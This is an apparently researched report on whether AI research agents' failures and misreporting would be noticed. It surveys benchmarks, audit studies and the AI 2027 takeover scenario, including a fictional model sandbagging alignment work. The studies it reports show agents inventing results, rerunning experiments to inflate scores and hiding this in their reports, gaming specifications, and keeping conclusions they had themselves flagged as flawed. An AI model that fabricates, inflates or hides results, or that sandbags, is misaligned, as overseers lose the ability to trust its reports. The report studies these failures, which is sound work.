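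His remaining argument is that automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because capabilities have clear scores. On one test of fixing real software bugs, the best models went from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. A model cannot fake a high score on such a test by guessing what its examiners want to hear, whereas it might be able to fake good behaviour. In behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it was being tested in about 1% of cases, but probes, which look for signs of particular thoughts in a model's internal activity, found signs that it suspected this in about 29%. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that capabilities research is ultimately judged by hard measures such as revenue.

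One member of Lermen's audience objected, suggesting that people have failed to solve some basic alignment problems because the mathematics is too hard, and that an AI that is good at mathematics might suddenly make them tractable. Another pointed out that there are few alignment researchers, so AI help might speed up their work more than it speeds up the larger field. Lermen thought both outcomes were possible but unlikely, because researchers still disagree about what alignment means and companies have a commercial reason to use most of their computing power for capabilities. Anthropic's results on the ten known failures give the objections some support, at least for the part of alignment that researchers can already measure.

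Faster research might also produce better oversight. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats oversight as a race in which better AI is both harder to monitor and more useful for building monitors. People keep up as long as they catch uncooperative models early enough to keep getting honest help from them. If they fall behind, they lose the help they need to catch up. Small early differences could therefore have a large effect on whether oversight keeps up.

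*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking the gap between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Lermen's forecast would be in doubt if agents took over more and more of the work while that gap stayed the same or narrowed, or if alignment methods kept pace with capabilities on problems discovered after the methods were invented.

### A memo and a two-month lead

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) combines all of these worries in a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write it, and they have since moved their expected dates later and then, in 2026, earlier again.

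The first sign comes in April 2027, when OpenBrain's new model, Agent-3, sometimes makes weak results look stronger and even invents data. These incidents become rarer with more training, but the staff cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. By then it has switched from reasoning in English to reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read.

By September its successor, Agent-4, does most of the research, with 300,000 copies making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then Agent-3, which helps to supervise it, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Either finding could be a fluke, and the probes have given false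 alarms before, but together they suggest that Agent-4 is working against the company.

The safety team writes a memo and asks the company to stop using Agent-4 while they investigate. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the government sets up a committee to run OpenBrain jointly with its executives. The committee hears both sides, and the chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring so that the company can continue at almost full speed.

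At that point the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races ahead and one in which it slows down. The problem has been detected and disclosed, though late and through a leak. The committee still disagrees about what the evidence means. Clear proof might justify giving up OpenBrain's two-month lead, but such a short lead leaves very little time to look for proof.

A scenario cannot show how likely any of this is, and parts of *AI 2027* give some support to people who expect useful warnings. Although it was written by people worried about AI takeover, in the story a weaker model catches a stronger one, the public finds out, and the government steps in before control is lost. *AI 2027* also predicts that if the first AIs to automate AI research still do most of their thinking in honest, readable English, misbehaviour will be much easier to notice and the story will be more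 hopeful.

The slower ending depends on OpenBrain learning that Agent-4 is misaligned and shutting it down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario also by the AI Futures Project, changes that part of the story and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind.

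## How research agents fail at machine-learning work

Both sides of the dispute expect research agents to fail often, but they disagree about whether the failures will be obvious or silent. Several groups of researchers have tested this. In early 2025, agents often could not get an experiment to run. By August 2026, they could run hundreds without help, but they chose weak experiments and concluded too much from them. In October, two more tests found agent reports that left out or contradicted what the agents' own records showed.

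### From crashed experiments to unsound ones

The early tests used verifiable tasks. OpenAI's MLE-bench enters an agent in 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent trains a model, and a program compares the model's score with those of the human competitors. METR's RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests are objective and cheap to repeat, but only because every task comes with a fixed measure of success.

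Agents now do very well at this kind of work, and have beaten the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a similar contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy in the shortest time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best existing program, which took 1.98 seconds on one chip, but Claude Fable 5 did. As the title indicates, Fable also led in specification gaming, also called reward hacking. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers work that needs judgment. Models designed evaluations as part of that work, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable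 Tasks* (2026).

Complete experiments were much harder for the agents of early 2025. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) drew 461 tasks from 51 published AI papers. It gave each agent a research question, an outline of the method and part of the code, then compared the agent's design, code and conclusion with the original paper's. The better agents scored 20–35% on single parts of an experiment, such as design or code. At most 0.5% of experiments were correct in every part and also ran.

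Many of these failures were obvious. In the execution phase, 29% of the problems came from missing or misconfigured software and 24% from faulty scripts or missing files. But some agents wrote plausible answers without running the experiment, so even a crash can go unnoticed if the agent fills in the missing results in its report.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, mostly in August 2025, on 30 questions about how language models behave, all already answered in published papers. The agents received the question and the data but not the method or the answer. An AI grader split each agent's conclusion into separate claims and checked them against the published findings. The score, F1, combines precision *P* (the percentage of the agent's claims that are right) with recall *R* (the percentage of the published findings it recovers), as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect score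 is 100. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7, and Codex running GPT-5 averaged 41.9.

Agents made most of their errors when planning the research or drawing conclusions, rather than when writing and running code. One task was to test whether language models show racial bias in medicine. The human researchers had removed every sign of race from a set of clinical notes, then added a single racial label and changed nothing else, so that only the label could explain a change in the model's answers. All four agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race. Their code worked and their numbers were real, but the comparison could not show whether the model was biased. Two of the four agents scored zero in all three of their runs, and none averaged above 34.2.

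Wang and colleagues checked whether the agents' claims marked false could be valid discoveries made by a different method, since a grader with only the published answer would mark those wrong too. Only 5–11% were plausible alternatives, while 76–95% contradicted the published finding or had nothing to do with the question.

The agents were also erratic. On one task Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. Anyone who repeats such a task will notice the problem, but repeating the racial-bias study wouldn't reveal its error, because every agent left out the same step every time.

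### Four attempts at a whole paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used a chain of six agents, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to take a project from idea to outline, then had Claude Code run the experiments and write the paper. Three of their four projects failed, and they describe how each failure was discovered.

In the first, agents playing the card game Hanabi were supposed to learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The coding agent kept installing an abandoned version of the game software, even after instructions to use another. It also reduced the method to a stripped-down program and wrote in the code that this was only a quick skeleton, so anyone who opened the file could see the problem.

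The second project tested a new way of planning several moves ahead. Training was so slow that the agent completed less than 1% of the steps in an hour. It treated the delay as an error, replaced the planning method with a simpler standard one, and kept the original name. The system's evaluating agent noticed that the name no longer fit, and that the replacement and its rival had both scored near-perfectly on a test too easy to separate them.

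In the third project, the agent rebuilt an existing method as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a reward of zero at every step. Part of the baseline therefore learned nothing, and the baseline as a whole performed 95% below the published level. The evaluating agent caught this too and rated the experiment invalid. If nobody had known the published level, the faulty baseline could have made the new method look like a breakthrough.

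The fourth project ended in an accepted paper. It began as a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) by checking whether the model's answers to the same prompt disagree. The detector missed 85–98% of harmful prompts, partly because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words each time. The system then wrote about why the idea had failed. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper as one of 48 from 254 submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human assessed it, and it passed an audit of its code.

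The reviewers did not see the flaws that people had removed. Trehan and Chopra had to intervene when the system failed to flag meaningless outputs and statistically insignificant results, and they toned down drafts that overemphasized positive findings. Across the projects, Claude Code tended to call its work the first of its kind regardless of the results.

They sort what went wrong into six patterns:

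- falling back on habits from training, such as outdated software
- drifting to a simpler method when the planned one proves difficult
- forgetting earlier decisions during long projects
- declaring success despite clear failure
- lacking the practical knowledge that published papers leave out
- having poor taste in experiments, for example running a test only once

The fourth pattern matters most for warning. Trehan and Chopra traced it to evaluating agents, which often read the coding agent's summary instead of the raw logs, so their evaluations shared its optimism. They recommend making evaluators work from the logs. The study covered four projects, each tried once or twice, which is too few to show how common any of these failures are, and the models it used are now old.

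### Two questions from unpublished papers

An accepted paper is weak evidence that an agent can do research. In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the subject thoroughly, so they ran shadow evaluations (the NeurIPS experiment described earlier in this report) and had the original authors grade the results as they would conference submissions.

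The agent was given two research questions. The first, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The second, from a team that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models get worse without any outward sign when new data differ from the examples they were trained on. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly.

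Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Each had $3,000 of model credits, a separate computing budget and web access, and could hand jobs to subagents. They originally had five days, but both submitted drafts that they themselves rated below the standard for acceptance, so the researchers gave them a sixth. People intervened two other times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for a more readable paper.

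The personality paper received 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, called its choices of experiment "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits by hand, such as cheerfulness and formality, without a principled reason. After training a model on cheerful text, it judged whether the model had become more cheerful largely by counting cheerful words. Nguyen said the alarm paper's agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could.

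The agents handled the engineering far better than expected. Before the runs, nine of the researchers' collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed everything that broke except the OpenClaw bug. Both graders were impressed by the agents' reading of earlier work and found the agents' opening ideas similar to what they had first tried themselves.

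Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five weaknesses, including poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The agents also tested ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and when they ran into problems, they did not find creative ways around them. Africa noticed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded one after another.

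The agents were also bad at starting over. The personality agent planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never went back to any of them, though it had more than 100 hours left. Both had little sense of their resources, and one declared itself finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Finally, they forgot instructions. Both papers ran over NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which is enough for the conference to reject a paper unread.

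### Criticism answered with caveats

The agents had been told about most of these problems. Each could send its draft to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance.

The AI reviewer's objections closely matched those of the human experts. Nguyen saw a huge leap, and the AI reviewer had already written that six failed statistics do not prove that no statistic would work. Africa complained about hand-picked traits, a selection the AI reviewer had called "the friendliest possible case". Someone who had read the AI reviews would have known what was wrong with both papers before any expert read them.

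The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the papers were more or less honest, but they kept the same weak experiments. One AI review criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Kirgis and colleagues think the reviews didn't prioritize problems clearly enough, since they listed fatal objections alongside many trivial ones and the agents treated them as similarly important. The reviewing subagent was also too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

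Both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so we can't yet conclude that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad.

The papers did include caveats. Nguyen gave the alarm paper the lowest possible score but praised its honesty about its limitations. The researchers also read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. In five cases a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it before the final draft. A company that received these two papers would have had a bad result labelled as doubtful, which is much better than a silent error, provided that someone reads past the headline finding.

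The researchers repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left little to test the one it chose. It found real data containing the right kind of change, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. Otherwise it failed in much the same way as the first agent. It also reported a negative result honestly.

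Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards grand negative conclusions. The OpenClaw bug wiped part of the agents' working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other, but the two papers were about equally poor. Some experts in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a *Nature* report, thought that the agents had too few guardrails and that tighter software would solve part of the problem. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will improve itself explosively, and its members say so openly. They published the reviews, and the logs and code for the paper that is now public, so that others can check their interpretation.

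### Newer models and less candid reports

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the shadow evaluations. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the team plans to repeat the exercise regularly. The closest test of later models is InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had access to the internet.

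Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeatedly trained nearly identical versions of the same method so that luck would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

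Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look effective. Suppose chance alone moves such a method's score from run to run, with a standard deviation of one point. If an agent trains it ten times and reports the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 points too high, assuming a normal distribution. With fifty runs, it will be about 2.2 points too high. Each number in the report is a real measurement, so readers can't see the problem unless they learn how many runs there were.

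Epoch AI then tried models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method that partly copied the published technique. It had searched the code it was given for the technique's name, but its report did not mention the source. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique, gave up after several bad results, and claimed a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Neither fully matched the original, so a shortage of ideas is only part of the models' trouble. Owen and Bye nonetheless call progress exceptionally fast and say that models a year earlier would have done far worse.

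Kirgis and colleagues' results for Fable 5 may understate the abilities of the models Anthropic can use internally. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, though they are still seeking access, and they note that the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. If companies routinely impose such limits, outsiders will be testing weaker AI researchers than the ones companies use internally.

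GPT-5.6 Sol behaved honestly in the shadow evaluation and misleadingly in InnovationEval. The most obvious difference between the two is that in InnovationEval it had to raise a number, while in the shadow evaluation it had to write a paper that would satisfy a reviewer. That explanation would fit what people know about reward hacking, but one run of each evaluation is too few to be sure.

A larger October study, mostly outside machine learning, found worse misreporting. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on questions from scientists at US national laboratories, in fields from plasma physics to scientific machine learning. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 (84%) failed a research integrity check. They usually failed because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that the agent's own records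 contradicted.

That figure needs caution because an AI judge graded the papers, and a paper had to pass every counted item on the integrity checklist (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). One mismatch between the text and the code was enough to fail it. The 114 papers therefore range from careless to fabricated, but even careless mismatches are errors that someone reading only the paper would miss.

### Which failures announce themselves

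The failures in these studies differ in what it takes to notice them.

| Failure | Reported by | Kind | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing software, broken scripts | Kon and colleagues | Obvious | The error message |
| Overlong, unreadable paper | Kirgis and colleagues | Obvious | A glance at the paper |
| Sweeping conclusion from thin data | Kirgis and colleagues | Obvious to an expert | A careful reading |
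| Simpler method under the old name | Trehan and Chopra | Silent | Comparing the code with the plan |
| Baseline trained on zeros | Trehan and Chopra | Silent | Comparing its score with published ones |
| Best of many lucky runs | Owen and Bye | Silent | Counting the runs in the logs |
| Work that never happened | Welleck | Silent | Looking for the output files |
| Missing control | Wang and colleagues | Silent | Knowing which control the question needs |

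The most obvious failures are in engineering and presentation. Agents have improved most at engineering, going from broken set-ups in 2025 to repairing their own machines. The comparison is loose because the tests used different tasks and software, but it suggests that the easiest failures to notice are disappearing first, while errors of design and interpretation remain.

Most of the silent errors in the table left evidence in the artifacts. Fable 5 wrote down why it was rerunning its experiments, and the baseline's zeros were in the code. A company could catch many such errors with little effort by having another program compare each report with the logs behind it, as long as agents keep full and honest records. An outsider who receives only the report could not make that comparison.

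The missing control is harder to detect, because a step the agent never thought of does not appear in any log. Wang and colleagues could spot it because human researchers had already done the study properly. In nearly all of these tests, the graders similarly had a published answer, a rival method or months of work on the same question to draw on. A company using agents on a new problem has none of these. The tests are therefore good evidence that agents make such mistakes, but much weaker evidence that anyone would catch a particular mistake in practice.

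These failures have already served as a general warning, though. Within about eighteen months, several independent groups publicly reported that agents overstate their results, often releasing the evidence. Any developer that now takes an agent's report at face value is ignoring a known problem. This supports the view that failures will be visible early, at least for failures that a well-designed test can provoke.

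Some of these errors may soon become rarer. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design studies in political economy better than the published work of a leading political scientist, though they mostly fail to choose better questions. The best models also now beat human experts on TasteVal, a test of how efficiently models choose AI experiments. If agents learn to include the right controls but keep picking dull questions, they will waste money without misleading anyone. Better research skills are less likely to stop agents from rerunning a useless method until it looks good, because the models that did this already recognized it as wrong.

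## Whether reviewers catch the errors

Reviewers will usually catch the kinds of honest error described in the last section if they can read the agent's code and logs. With only the finished report, they will miss many of these errors and may do no better than guessing. The evidence comes mainly from AI reviewers, because few people have time to read the complete record of even one run. Reviewers can also be mistaken, and when one disagrees with an agent, the agent is sometimes right.

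### What a finished paper gives away

Human peer review is the traditional check on research, and it is noisy. NeurIPS ran the two-committee experiment mentioned earlier twice, in 2014 and 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of both experiments, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. That is a lot of disagreement for a conference that rejects most papers. If two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100 and disagree on 25, each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts. Two committees that picked their 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38 on average.

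These experiments tested whether reviewers agree about a paper's merit, including how new and interesting it is, so they don't show how many errors reviewers miss. But NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments and doesn't expect them to verify every line. Submissions have also grown so fast that many papers go to non-experts, who have little chance of finding a faulty line of code.

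Invented results are a better test of whether reviewers notice errors. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research topics from machine-learning workshops and had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, do the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. In the logs, when a program crashed or needed missing software, the agent tended to generate plausible numbers and carry on, even when instructed not to make up results.

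Ten experienced conference reviewers then graded papers written by agents, two to a paper. They caught some invented results because the numbers were implausible. One reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. That reviewer would probably have missed an invented score of 0.51. An AI judge that could also open the code and logs caught more invented results, and it gave a lower average score for soundness (3.73 out of 10, against the human reviewers' 4.42).

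Chen and colleagues also found that the AI judge's scores differed from a person's about as much as two people's scores differed from each other. They take this as support for using the judge in place of human reviewers, but matching the level of agreement between two people is a modest standard, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of a paper with the record behind it. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to audit projects by two open-source AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. It checked for four flaws: choosing unsuitable tests, letting test answers leak into training, misusing a measure of success, and reporting only the attempts that did best on the test. For each flaw, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw.

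| What the auditor read | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the papers. This is partly because Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws by hand. For example, they created leaks by changing the code to include the test data in the training data and editing the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no sign of the leak. The comparison is therefore lopsided but not unrealistic, because a genuine leak may not change a paper's wording either.

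Even with the logs and code, the auditor raised many false alarms, which matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 reports, of which 50 are flawed. At the rates in the table, an auditor with full access would catch 39 of the 50 flawed reports and wrongly flag 285 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right. If half the reports were flawed, 72% of the flags would be right. An audit of this quality is therefore most useful while agents are still bad. As agents improve, a larger share of the flags staff check will be false alarms, unless the auditor improves too.

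### Experiments on the system itself

Some flaws are easier to find by testing a research system than by reading its papers. Luo and colleagues had Agent Laboratory choose four tests from a list of twenty, and shuffled the list each time. The system chose the first four in 82% of cases. Someone reading a single paper would see four named tests and have no reason to object. Luo and colleagues could see the pattern only because they ran the system about a thousand times.

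They also gave The AI Scientist v2 five versions of a project and let it choose which one to take forward. With the real test scores, it never chose the version that had done worst during development. When they swapped the test scores so that this version had the best score, the system chose it 49% of the time. A test score is a fair measure only if nobody used the test to pick the method, so this flaw could inflate results in any paper the system writes. Once someone has found the flaw, the developer can fix it for all of the system's papers.

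In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would look at the test answers during training. They secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that even a perfect method could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the answers, but The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set, and the papers it wrote did not always mention this.

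Anyone who knows about the wrong labels can see that a score of 100% is proof of an error, though an ordinary reader would take it for an excellent result. A company could plant similar traps in its own research to expose some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, without anyone having to read the logs. Each trap works only for errors that push a score past a known limit.

### Reading everything the agent left behind

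*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study that covers the whole research process, from the first idea to the agent's review of its own report. Its task collection, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks in seven scientific fields. In the 70 open-ended tasks, the agent is told what a field believed and what remained puzzling, but not how the scientists who published on the question approached it or what they concluded. The other 30 tasks have a score to beat. Eight set-ups, each pairing a model with agent software, attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each.

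Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and wrote down what went wrong until they stopped finding new kinds of failure. They found 45 kinds, many of which cannot be seen in the agent's report. For example, an agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran.

One agent was measuring the errors of weather forecasts. Its program crashed because two tables had different shapes, and the agent corrected only half of a formula in response. The program then divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240), which made every error √(240/121), or about 1.41, times its correct size. The main result came out as 37.9 metres when it should have been about 26.9. Because the mistake enlarged all the forecasts' errors equally, the better forecast still had the smaller error and nothing in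 the report looked odd. In another run, an agent cited a Volkswagen web page as the primary source for its most important figures, but the log contains no sign that it opened the page.

Fei and colleagues could not have experts read all 800 runs this closely, so they built an AI judge. It runs on Claude Opus 5, has access to everything the agent produced, and can rerun calculations that look suspicious. They tested it on 50 runs that three experts had labelled, and compared it with the same model reading only the transcript in a single pass.

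The judge with full access found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, while the transcript-only judge found 63.5%. Precision, the share of a judge's flags that the experts accepted, was 85.4% with full access and 70.2% without.

Both figures measure agreement with human labels, so a flaw that the experts and a judge both missed does not lower that judge's figure. The experts had also refined their categories on those 50 runs, over five rounds of discussion. Besides the extra files, the better judge had a detailed checklist and could spend 90 minutes or longer on a run, so the files may not explain the whole gap. But a transcript already contains much more than a finished report, so someone reading only the report would probably do worse than either judge.

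The judge recorded 12,712 failures across the 800 runs, nearly 16 per run. It found exaggerated findings or hidden negative results in 78% of runs, and code that didn't match the described method in 72%. Engineering faults made up 8% of the failures.

These totals are less reliable than the comparison between judges. The judge was instructed to find 25 to 40 issues in each run, and a program normally sent back any review with fewer than 28. A judge that must find 28 problems will include some doubtful ones. Fei and colleagues observe that all eight set-ups made unsupported claims at nearly the same rate, and argue that stronger models are unlikely to stop doing so. The quota weakens this argument because it may have made the models look more alike than they are.

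Outright fabrication varied much more. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100 for each model, in which the judge found it.

| Model | Invented sources or untraceable data | Invented results | Invented citations or steps in the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 3 | 27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 6 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 29 | 39 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23 | 19 | 42 |
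| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 23 | 58 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 25 | 36 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61 | 6 | 66 |

The judge was built on a Claude model and might be lenient towards other Claude models, but it still found that Opus 4.8 had exaggerated its findings or hidden negative ones in 86 runs, more than any other model except Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Fabrication is also the easiest kind of failure to prove, because a run either produced the number or didn't. Whether a conclusion goes too far is partly a matter of opinion. If stronger models invent less but exaggerate as much as before, reviewers will have fewer errors they can prove, and a larger share of the errors will be open to dispute.

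### Flaws that the agent had already found

In 82.5% of AutoResearchEval runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then delivered the conclusion unchanged, which made this the most common failure. One agent, forecasting the energy used to heat and cool buildings, reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had barely learned anything, so beating it meant very little. The agent wrote in its own review that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

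The assignment partly explains this figure. Its review stage required agents to add a critical review naming the weakest point in their argument, but did not require them to fix it. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in this group of patterns than in those where a file contradicts the report.

The finding is more encouraging than it first appears, because the agents' criticism of their own work was rarely mistaken. The judge found only three of the 800 runs in which a review invented a problem, so reading the reviews is an easy way to catch errors early. AI reviewers of the two NeurIPS papers likewise raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. Fei and colleagues suggest that a system could withhold a report until the agent had changed either the result or the claim. But if a company did this and its training rewarded agents for getting reports released, they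 might learn to leave the criticism out.

### When the reviewer is wrong

When an agent and a reviewer disagree, the reviewer is sometimes wrong, although so far such disagreements have counted against the agent. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found several examples in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, though it at first appeared to have failed several of these. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

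Other physics tests have the same problem on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, mostly at Yale, audit six widely used benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors by models, only 19 were real. Of the rest, 194 came from a badly posed question or a wrong reference answer, and in 95 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grading program gave no credit for a tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18.

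GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, one of the benchmarks, before the audit and 87.5% after it, though the second score covers fewer questions and uses the auditors' own answers. On four of the six benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected all of the model's attempts, so they could not find wrong answers that a grader had accepted.

Such mistakes cause a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reference answers in a test are wrong. If a model gets 400 questions wrong, nearly all of its apparent failures are real. If a later model gets only 10 wrong, graders will still mark about 60 of its answers wrong, about 50 of them because the reference answer is wrong. Staff who investigate those 60 cases will learn to suspect the test first. They will usually be right, but they could come to dismiss the ten real failures.

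A bad score can also have a trivial cause. One agent in AutoResearchEval did largely competent work on a computational chemistry problem but scored zero because its results file lacked two pairs of brackets. Another run, by Claude Opus 4.8, received full marks even though the agent's own review called its central comparison partly circular. Someone who saw only the scores would have worried about the wrong run. Ansari and colleagues add that developers who train models to do well on faulty tests risk penalising correct reasoning.

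The errors that remain in the strongest models are also harder to spot. In *TheoPhysEval*, some weaker models made mistakes that an expert would have noticed at once, such as applying five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5's mistakes were subtler. On one problem, it used starting values from a relevant published paper instead of the ones the question specified. Ansari and colleagues describe a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked out three numbers correctly but then added their reciprocals, when the question had asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. A grader with a reference answer will catch this error immediately, but a reviewer following the argument could easily miss it.

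### Why a proof is easier to check

Mathematicians can check their work with a proof checker, a program such as Lean that almost never misses an error of logic. It accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules, and it shows where a step fails. Persuasive writing and the author's reputation don't affect the result.

This has changed what people can safely accept from an AI. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a formal proof of its solution in September 2026. Some of the people who set agents to work on open problems had no formal expertise in mathematics. A proof checker would let them safely accept a long proof that they could not have judged themselves.

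People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, since a slightly wrong definition can result in a valid proof of something else. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so a few experts can study it closely. A proof checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem matters.

Physics lies in between. Many calculations have a definite answer, but choosing what to calculate takes judgment. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of agent system that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. The lack of a proof checker may be one reason, because an agent that can test every attempt finds out sooner when it is on the wrong track.

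Most claims in machine learning are even harder to prove. Whether one training method is better than another can't be derived from axioms, because it depends on the data, the models, the settings and how many times the researcher tried. A program can check whether each number in a report came from a real run, and often whether the code does what the text describes. But the medical racial-bias experiments described earlier could pass both checks, because their error was in the design.

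## Whether cheating and deliberate sabotage would show

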